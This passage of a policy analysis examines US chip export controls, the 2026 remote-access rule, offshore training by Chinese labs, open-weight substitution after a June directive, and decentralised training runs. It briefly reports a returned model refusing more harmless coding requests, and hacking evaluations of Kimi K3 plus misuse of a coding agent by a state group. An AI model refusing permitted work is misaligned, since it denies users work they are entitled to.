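The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of training on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand and of copying an Anthropic model through distillation.

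Nobody publishes a count of the computing Chinese companies rent abroad. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 per cent of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The figure would be 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. She also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that 23 per cent of China's computing in 2026 is rented abroad, about two-thirds of that in South-East Asia.

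ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total, including what its companies rent abroad, at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. Multiplying that total by South-East Asia's share gives roughly 430,000 H100-equivalents in the region. ChinaTalk's range for the total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so the regional figure could be from under 300,000 to over 700,000. Even the low end is a large amount of computing to move within a few years, and the companies did so without moving their headquarters.

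### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. In August, while the bill was still before the Senate, BIS's enforcement staff began investigating overseas rentals. In November the administration acted through the export regulations without waiting for the bill.

The new rule requires data centres that rent to Chinese companies to get a licence, even if they take on those customers after they already have the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. BIS decides applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban. It exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next.

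The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 760 chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule and SB 53. Splitting the work between sites doesn't necessarily keep the total below 12 million, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one.

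The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The effects began before the deadline. Nvidia told partners in South-East Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has delayed its next flagship model, only partly because of the rule. The model had already fallen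 behind, partly because US labs had become better at preventing distillation, and the new restrictions could delay it further.

Larger companies are moving some of the money back to China. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had set aside money to spend on Nvidia chips and computing in 2027, and some of it will now go to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report of 2 December. Tencent may redirect as much as half of its budget. But Chinese chip factories can't keep up with demand, and people familiar with the plans expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China." Some of the training that would have taken place in Malaysia may therefore not happen anywhere.

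In early December much of the activity was probably still offshore, because existing tenants had until February and the companies were waiting to see how strictly the US government would enforce the rule. But they had been free to train abroad only as long as the government didn't restrict rentals. Because the chips were American technology, BIS could regulate them in Johor almost as easily as in Texas.

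### Manus moves to Singapore

Unlike Alibaba, Manus moved its headquarters and many of its key staff. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, launched an AI agent from China in March 2025 that could do tasks such as researching a topic or building a website. The company wasn't a frontier lab, because its agent ran on other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude. The American venture capital firm Benchmark then led a $75 million investment in the company.

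Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have banned Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop certain advanced AI systems and required them to report other investments in Chinese AI companies. Benchmark's lawyers reportedly concluded that the rules didn't cover its investment in Manus because Manus built on existing models, but the Treasury asked about the deal anyway. That summer, Manus moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore and laid off most of its remaining staff in China.

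Benchmark invested before Manus moved, so the move can't explain how Manus got the money. But it made Manus a safer choice for the next American investor or buyer. Moving alone wouldn't have been enough to avoid the Treasury's rules, which also cover companies at least half owned by Chinese citizens. Manus had other reasons to leave China, including its many customers abroad and its reliance on American models that weren't officially available there.

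Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for a reported price of more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale had complied with the country's rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it.

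Manus is evidence that investment restrictions can help push a small company abroad, and that a company may still be within its home government's reach after it leaves. Beijing intervened even though Manus had few physical assets and had already moved, so a frontier lab would be much easier to stop.

### Getting a missing input and avoiding a cost

Alibaba went abroad for chips that US rules prevented it from buying, and Manus wanted access to American capital. A US lab already has both, so its reason to move would be to avoid legal fees, testing costs and delays on work it can already do.

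The earlier condition for relocation, e × C − L > r × M, shows why this matters. C is the regulatory cost of staying, L is the yearly loss from being somewhere with fewer chips, researchers or customers, and M is the one-off cost of moving. For Alibaba's training runs, L was negative because going abroad gave it more chips, and M was small because it could lease computers in Johor and leave its researchers in Hangzhou. Alibaba would have gained from moving even if C had been zero. A US lab would normally have a positive L and a large M, so moving would make sense only if C were high.

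Alibaba was getting around a foreign government's rule, whereas a US lab that left to avoid American regulation would be defying the government with the most power over its chips, staff and bank accounts. Manus is a closer comparison because its own government objected to the sale, and Beijing's response suggests how a US president might react.

So offshore training by Chinese companies is weak evidence that compliance costs would drive American labs away, but better evidence about the effect of prohibitions. If Congress banned training above a certain size, a US lab would lack something it needed, as Alibaba did, and would have a much stronger reason to train abroad. It would still need chips that the US government couldn't cut off. Garcia Herrero reports that two leading Chinese AI chips perform 55 to 75 per cent below the H100, which is several years old.

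The June 2026 order was a prohibition too, but Anthropic couldn't have got around it by sending its foreign staff to London.

### Do the host countries regulate less?

DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, trained its models in China, according to The Irish Times. It faced the same Chinese rules as Alibaba but had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the US bans took effect. This suggests that access to chips, rather than looser AI rules, drew Alibaba and ByteDance to South-East Asia, though DeepSeek also works closely with the Chinese chip maker Huawei and may have had political reasons to stay.

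Ma (2026), in *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*, reports that Alibaba's cloud business plans to open in Finland and the Netherlands and expand in Germany and France, as well as in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. The choice of four EU countries also suggests that Alibaba isn't looking for light regulation. An analyst quoted in the article attributes expansion by Chinese cloud companies partly to customers who want their data kept nearby and to the need for computing and power. These plans are for a cloud business, however, and don't show where Alibaba will train its models.

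South-East Asia has advantages that have little to do with AI law. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, mentions land, electricity, growing digital markets and governments willing to deal with both Washington and Beijing. In Johor, contracted data centre capacity grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research. Not all of this growth came from Chinese companies. Satariano and Wu (2026), in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, describe both Chinese technology companies and American ones, which could already buy the best chips at home, investing billions of dollars in Malaysian data centres.

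The November rule may bring more American companies to the region, because they are exempt from its licence requirement for the five named countries. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun approaching US clients to replace Chinese demand. If those clients sign leases, American AI computing in Malaysia will grow because the rule made the space harder to rent to their Chinese rivals. That growth could be mistaken for evidence that US regulation is driving American companies abroad.

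### American data centres in the Gulf

US companies' projects in the Gulf are a better test of what draws American AI computing abroad. The best known is Stargate UAE, a planned 1 gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle. Together AI's 250 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, mentioned earlier, is a smaller example.

These projects need export licences, so avoiding licensing can't be the reason for them. Microsoft had to get US permission to send advanced Nvidia chips to its own data centres in the UAE. The November rule restored earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's exclusion for US companies as part of the new requirements for Malaysia and four other named countries. A US company that chose sites only to avoid chip licences would build in the United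 States, or choose Malaysia over Abu Dhabi.

Power is a more likely reason. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the value of data centre sites and finds that the time it takes to get power matters most, well ahead of energy prices and tax incentives. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 per cent of its total value. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a 1 gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion, over three times the $1.4 billion a year that all regulation cost the large lab in the earlier example. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the data centre's owner bears the cost of the delay and may not be the lab, but the gap is large enough to affect where companies build.

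Permits and grid connections cause much of that delay, so regulation in a broader sense does matter. But these planning and electricity rules would affect a data centre running ordinary web servers just as much as one used by a frontier lab. Relaxing export licensing or repealing SB 53 wouldn't get either connected to the grid any sooner.

Money is harder to separate from power as a reason to build in the Gulf. Gulf governments have large investment funds and want data centres on their own territory, so a lab may build there partly to please an investor. But capital alone is a weak explanation, because the same funds also pay for data centres in the United States, and a lab can take their money without moving its computing to the Gulf. The Emirati fund MGX is one of the original backers of Stargate's American sites, and in 2025 the UAE promised to finance US data centres at least as large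 as those it was getting.

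## Whether restrictions send customers to open-weight models

A company that loses access to an American model can download a different one, whereas Alibaba needed a data centre in Johor to get the chips US rules denied it. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and a restriction that sends customers to them is a case of displacement.

### Why export rules leave published weights alone

The EAR generally don't cover published software and technology. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), lists library collections, open conferences and posting on a public website as examples. Anyone who gets the material must be free to pass it on, so the terms of release matter. The MIT licence, which some open-weight developers use, lets anyone copy, change and sell a model. A lab that let people download its weights but forbade them to pass them on would have a weaker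 claim to the exclusion.

Open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because, according to Tech Policy Press, a licence can't control who receives a file that anyone can already get.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 followed the same logic. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial* (2025), the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The threshold for needing a licence would therefore have risen as open models improved. If the best open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a lab would not have needed a licence to export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. A lab could also have exempted one of its own closed models by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

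The rule also covered private models built on open ones. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS would control such a model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. If the most advanced open model had been trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a company could have added 3 × 10^25 without needing a licence, because a quarter of the total would have been 5.75 × 10^25. Adding 10^26 operations would have brought the model under control. ArentFox Schiff measures the 25 per cent against the most advanced open model instead of the total, but the result is the same in both examples.

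The Bureau of Industry and Security set strict security conditions for data centres that wanted its standing approval to receive advanced chips. The centres could have no windows around their core servers and needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system. A final clause exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code" from all the conditions, so a company could have lost its approval for keeping weights in a poorly guarded building but not for publishing them.

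### What a lab would gain by publishing

A US lab gets little advantage under export law by publishing its weights today. BIS never enforced its control on model weights and removed it in November 2026, and the leading closed labs mostly sell access to their models rather than the weights anyway.

Avoiding the federal review before release is a better reason, because the review exempts open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two explanations for the exemption. Anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, so a voluntary safety review is of limited use, and the administration probably wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source".

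A large lab that published its best model to avoid licensing waits would save little compared with what it would lose. In the earlier example, two 30-day waits cost a lab $822 million a year, or about 1.6 per cent of its $50 billion revenue. If the lab published the model, any cloud company could sell access to it without paying the lab. Publishing would leave the lab worse off if this competition cost it more than 1.6 per cent of its revenue, which seems almost certain. The lab would also be unable to ban abusive users or fix a jailbreak in copies that other people run.

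A small developer that makes money by hosting or customising its open models benefits from the exemption, but it would have published the models anyway. The incentive has also had little time to take effect, since officials finished the review framework only in August 2026.

In June, a lawyer might have argued that Anthropic could escape the directive by posting Fable 5's weights online, because the EAR would then no longer cover them. But that would have meant giving away the company's newest product to avoid a restriction that lasted 18 days. BIS can also narrow this exclusion for published material, as it already has for some encryption software and for files used to make guns.

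### Products launched after the June directive

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three launches in the days after the directive as the market's response, and write that the timing was no coincidence: a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, one from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, and a product from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The directive may have influenced the marketing, but the developers must have done most of the technical work before it was issued.

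Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers on Saturday 13 June, the day after the directive, and published the weights under the MIT licence on 16 June. The model has about 750 billion parameters, and its weights take up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.ai says it trained the GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Huawei chips. It must have started work on a model this large before the directive.

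However, Z.ai could have chosen the release date at short notice. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* notes that Chinese labs have sometimes published weights within hours of finishing training, and that a Saturday release is unusual. It suggests that Z.ai wanted to exploit a different grievance against Anthropic, over hidden safeguards that affected AI researchers. The export order probably influenced the slogan too, since the model's documentation promised "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis.

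Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts amid Anthropic Fable 5* reports that Z.ai's shares rose as much as 42 per cent on 22 June, taking its market value above HK$1 trillion, or about $128 billion. The model was also very good, so the directive alone can't explain the rise. Interconnects calls it the first open-weight model that felt right as a general agent in coding tools, and had long expected usage to jump once an open model reached that level.

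Foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 could still use other American models. On one test of long office tasks, Fable 5 scored 1,587, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. If these scores work like chess ratings, a grader would prefer GLM-5.2's work to Opus 4.8's about 37 per cent of the time, and to Fable 5's about 14 per cent of the time. So the best substitute on this test was Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, which the directive didn't cover. Customers who chose GLM-5.2 instead probably did so because of price or the risk of another order.

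Sakana's Fugu Ultra is an online service that splits a task among other companies' models and combines their answers, not an open-weight model. In *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI advertises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" and mentions the restrictions on Fable and Mythos. But a Sakana spokesperson called the timing "entirely coincidental", according to The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026). Sakana launched the service on 22 June, after a trial with nearly 500 users that began on 25 April, according to the technology site Noqta. Sakana evidently had the product before the directive and adapted the sales pitch.

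That pitch is too strong. If one supplier withdraws a model, Fugu can switch to another, which is useful protection against an order like the one in June. But an order covering every leading US model would leave it with far fewer good alternatives. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that platforms including OpenRouter and Vercel have since adopted Fugu.

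Rio's model, Rio 3.5 Open, was a modified version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. In Beijing, the security company 360 presented a tool for finding software vulnerabilities and compared it to Mythos. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, conceded that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind American ones in basic capability.

### Other governments' plans

Governments reacted angrily. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission called the cutoff "another wake-up call", and President Macron of France warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. India was debating a $5 billion fund for sovereign AI, which a country controls itself.

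Much of this activity began before June. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes to*, counts about 135 government-funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries as of 2026. The directive gave supporters of these projects a new argument, but Kerry doesn't say how many of the projects began because of it.

Sovereign projects don't necessarily avoid American companies either. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 index in which about 70 per cent of projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Most countries adapt an open-weight model to their own language and data, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate costs less than $10 million per model. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese model. A free Chinese model may appeal to these governments mainly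 because training a competitive one from scratch would cost far too much.

Kerry was acting Commerce Secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. Foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology then too, and Kerry says the distrust has lasted. But American companies still have around 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, so customers can distrust a supplier for more than a decade and still buy from it.

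### The OpenRouter figures

OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic at the end of 2024, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. By 2026 they had overtaken all the others, with about 61 per cent of the usage of the leading models.

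The June directive can't explain most of that rise. Graylin and Rosenwasser published their figures, which cover about a year and a half of growth, on 1 July 2026, 19 days after the order. The figures don't give separate shares for the weeks before and after 12 June, so they can't show whether the directive changed the trend. Earlier US chip controls may have contributed by making Chinese open models better, without making American models harder to buy. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls pushed China into building cheaper open models.

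The two percentages also measure different things, since the figure of less than 2 per cent is a share of all traffic and the 61 per cent covers only the most popular models. If those models accounted for half of OpenRouter's traffic, 61 per cent of their usage would be about 30 per cent of the total, which is still a very large increase.

OpenRouter's users are also not typical of AI customers. The service is most useful to developers who want to compare models and switch easily, so its users are likely to move to a cheaper model sooner than most customers. Its figures don't include a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, or someone who pays for ChatGPT. They also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own servers, so they could understate the use of open-weight models by the customers most worried about losing access.

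Price is a simpler explanation for much of the growth. The table compares GLM-5.2 with two Anthropic models, using prices Tom's Hardware reported in June.

| | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |

On the office tasks, Fable 5 cost an average of $31 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $2.40. A developer who runs thousands of tasks a day has a good reason to use the cheaper model wherever it is adequate, whatever the US government does. *Anthropic lifts export curbs as AI sovereignty fears grow* (Tarre, 2026) quotes Eugene Cheah of Featherless.ai as saying that most organisations "do not need a Porsche for every journey". Cheah also says the directive may push more customers to open models, but his company sells infrastructure for running specialised ones.

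Low-priced models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending. If Chinese models cost $4.40 per million tokens and all others cost $25, Chinese models with 61 per cent of the tokens would receive only about 22 per cent of the spending.

GLM-5.2's weights came out four days after the directive, so a jump in the use of Chinese models in late June could be due to either event. One way to separate them would be to compare American and foreign customers after Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Both groups could buy GLM-5.2 at the same price, and both had lost Fable 5 in June because Anthropic switched it off for everyone. But foreigners had more reason to worry, since the order had targeted them and Anthropic might manage to keep Americans connected next time. If foreigners' use of Chinese models grew faster than Americans', the directive would be a likely cause. Equal growth wouldn't rule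 it out, because Americans might have feared another shutdown too.

### How far behind the best open model was

The quality gap between open and closed models limits how much business a restriction can push towards open ones. Interconnects measures this gap in time. GLM-5.2 came out 204 days after Claude Opus 4.5, which Interconnects considered the first model to reach that level in agentic coding. That lag of nearly seven months is within the usual estimate of six to nine.

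A month after GLM-5.2, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute and the American testing centre CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a program that runs code inside web browsers. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, which is making the target run any code the attacker wants. The best closed models achieved this on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average. If the 41 tasks are independent, Kimi K3's true success rate for this outcome on similar tasks is probably below about 7 per cent.

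The other test was to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

These results probably exaggerate the difference a customer would notice. The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards to find out how capable they were, and a customer can't do that. The version of Fable 5 that returned in July blocked more harmless coding requests than before, so a security team might have found the weaker open model more useful for some work. Hacking is also only one ability, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider Kimi K3 a capable general-purpose fallback.

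The gap has not closed since July, and it could widen. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got all its improvement from further training, according to SemiAnalysis. In November Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major releases if the new US chip rule cut off all its overseas computing. So although an earlier US restriction may have made customers more interested in Chinese models, the chip rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to keep those models competitive.

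### Who regulates a downloaded model

Chinese developers also face regulation at home. A public AI service needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 generative AI models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, and that products must display their filing numbers. The provider is responsible for its training data and its model's answers, and since September 2025 it has had to label AI-generated content. The regulator can fine the provider or suspend its service.

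On paper, the Chinese assessment is stricter than the voluntary American review, and it covers far more than the most capable models. This undermines the argument that Chinese companies develop AI without regulation while American ones struggle to comply with it. But the assessment has different aims, including control of political content, so a model that passes isn't necessarily safe in the sense American officials care about. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

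China's filing rules apply to services offered to the Chinese public, so they don't cover a copy of GLM-5.2 on a server in Frankfurt. A German bank that runs the model there has to obey German and EU law. The bank's own staff decide whether to keep the model's safeguards, and Z.ai doesn't see how they use it.

Whether a model is hosted by its developer or downloaded makes a large difference when someone misuses it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic could investigate because the attackers were using its service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer could not have monitored them or closed their accounts.

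The June directive was meant to keep hacking ability away from foreign military intelligence. If it sends ordinary customers to open-weight models, they will be using tools that no developer supervises. Intelligence agencies would gain nothing from that shift, since they could already download the same models.

Customers who run a model themselves need a lot of hardware. Just holding GLM-5.2's weights at full size would take 19 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting them at the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier would cost about $416,000 a year, though compressed versions of the model need fewer chips. Many customers will instead pay a hosting company, which can be shut down or told to stop offering the model.

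The US government may also restrict the open-weight models that customers might switch to. In July 2026, reports that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models led 179 technology founders and companies to write in protest. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement in favour of open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week. The two companies may have had security reasons, but they also compete with open-weight models for customers.

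China could stop its companies from publishing the weights of future models, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained and the computers to run them.

### Whether the switch helps rival developers

The case for displacement is stronger over several years than over the directive's 18 days. Woodward and Rogoyski compare displacement to satellite navigation. The United States ran GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou, even though GPS was free to use. A worried AI customer can test an open-weight model this month and move a few tasks to it without waiting for its government to build anything. Another sudden order would give it a reason to move more.

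So far the American labs' sales show no sign of a large loss of customers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026. By the end of October it was about $81 billion, up more than 70 per cent in roughly five months that included the withdrawal. Some foreign customers may have left while others more than replaced them, and the total doesn't show how much faster revenue would have grown without the directive.

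A customer who switches to an open-weight model may pay its developer nothing, even when buying access from a hosting company. Interconnects describes running GLM-5.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code tool through Fireworks, an American hosting company. Under the model's MIT licence, Fireworks owes the developer, Z.ai, nothing. Anthropic loses a sale, but the money stays in the United States, and Z.ai gains mainly in reputation.

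Reputation can still be worth a lot of money. At its June market value, Z.ai could have raised about $2.6 billion by selling new shares worth 2 per cent of the company, enough to pay for many training runs like the $69 million example if it could get the chips. But the US government has put Z.ai on a trade blacklist, and Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, so extra money may improve its next model less than it would improve an American lab's.

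Some customers will also keep an open model only as a backup. If a bank spends $416,000 a year to keep GLM-5.2 ready but still buys Claude for its daily work, it is protected against another directive and Anthropic loses little revenue. Anthropic would lose much more if the bank then found that the cheaper model was good enough for most of that work.

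## Training large models over the internet without a central operator

A bank that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers still relies on Z.ai, or another company with a large cluster of chips, to train the next version. Decentralised training could remove that reliance by letting people who each own a few machines train a model together over ordinary internet connections. No single company would have to supply the chips, and a licence requirement on one company wouldn't stop the work. Two projects trained models roughly this way in 2026, but the models were far smaller than frontier models, and the projects depended on companies more than the word "permissionless" suggests.

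### Why training normally needs fast links

Models are trained in steps. In the simplest arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. At the end of a step, each group has a list of proposed changes, one number per parameter. The groups must exchange and average these lists before any of them can start the next step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that chips do this several times a second.

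A home internet connection is far too slow to train a large model by exchanging updates at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 steps to train. At 32 bits per number, sending one set of changes and receiving the average would take about eight days on a 60-megabit-per-second connection, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

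Failures are also harder to handle when nobody owns all the machines. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues note in *Agora* (2026) that Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta could swap a broken chip for an identical one and restart from a saved copy of the model, but volunteers own different hardware and may switch it off without warning.

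### Exchanging updates less often

Google researchers published a training method called DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") in 2023. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps on its own share of the text. It then sends the total change in its weights to the other sites. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and start another round. Exchanging changes only once every 500 steps cut the required bandwidth 500-fold, with only a small loss in performance.

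Some loss of efficiency is hard to avoid, because the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run to reach the same performance. Nobody has tested the method at anything near that size.

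Compression reduces the traffic further. In Covenant-72B, one of the two 2026 runs, each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, with 12 bits for each change's position and 2 for its value. That takes 896 bits, while sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072, or 146 times as many. Each site stored what it left out and added most of it to the next round, so a small change that kept recurring would eventually add up to one large enough to send.

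DiLoCo is equally useful to a company that owns all its machines. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Gemma 4 models trained with this new version of the method averaged 64.1 per cent across several benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent with conventional training. Google wanted to keep training through hardware failures and use chips that would otherwise sit idle.

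### Splitting the model between machines

Under DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for anything large. The alternative is to give each machine a few of the model's layers. Each machine runs text through its layers and passes the intermediate results to the next. The last machine measures the error, and corrections travel back along the same route.

Machines with little memory can take part, but they have to communicate constantly. In Pluralis-8B, the other 2026 run, sending the uncompressed results for one 4,096-token text (671 megabits) over a 200-megabit-per-second connection would have taken more than three seconds at every handover. The company behind the run, Pluralis Research, designed the model so that a machine could send about a hundredth as many numbers without losing information, which cut the time to about 0.03 seconds.

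Larger models suit this method better in one respect. Doubling the width of a model's layers roughly doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for each other.

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger run, in which a company called Covenant AI organised the training of a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds, so their chips were working about 94.5 per cent of the time.

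Few hobbyists could have joined, because Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, an advanced data centre chip. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, but Covenant AI used updates from at most 20 in each round, and from 16.9 on average.

Covenant AI didn't choose the participants in advance, so it needed a way to catch cheats. Software called Gauntlet tested whether each update improved the model on a sample of text. It also checked that the update helped more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text, which made it harder for participants to submit someone else's work as their own. Gauntlet chose the best updates and rewarded the participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own token, TAO.

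The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slightly ahead of the 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 80.6 per cent against 84.3. Meta trained its model on nearly twice as many tokens, so this is a good result for the method. But LLaMA-2-70B came out in 2023, and Covenant-72B was far behind the best models of 2026.

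### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis trained a much smaller model, with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens, but used cheaper hardware. Over 40 days from 14 May 2026, outside contributors supplied 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting those that came back. For the same computing capacity, the system processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a conventional cluster of H100 chips.

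The model learned almost as well as one that Pluralis trained centrally for comparison, though the comparison covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both models used the same compression, so the result shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression hurt learning.

Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless but write that it "was not decentralized". A Pluralis server checked each machine's hardware and software, assigned it a place, and could expel it by refusing to renew its credentials. The company admitted about 60 outside machines at a time, and 404 of the 612 internet addresses that applied never got in. Pluralis also ran the first and last of the model's seven stages itself, and its machines there provided 30 per cent of the computing capacity. If its 20 machines in the middle stages were of the same kind, it supplied more than half the total.

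### Compute compared with the legal thresholds

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to correct the parameters. For Covenant-72B, the estimate is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10^23 operations (FLOP). For Pluralis-8B, it is about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, while Pluralis measured 3.08 × 10^22.

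The last two rows of the table use the earlier example of ten thousand rented chips.

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Compute needed to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold | 21 times as much | 390 times as much |
| Compute needed to reach the US states' 10^26 threshold | 210 times as much | 3,900 times as much |
| Time on ten thousand chips | 13 hours | 43 minutes |
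| Cost of renting those chips | $330,000 | $18,000 |

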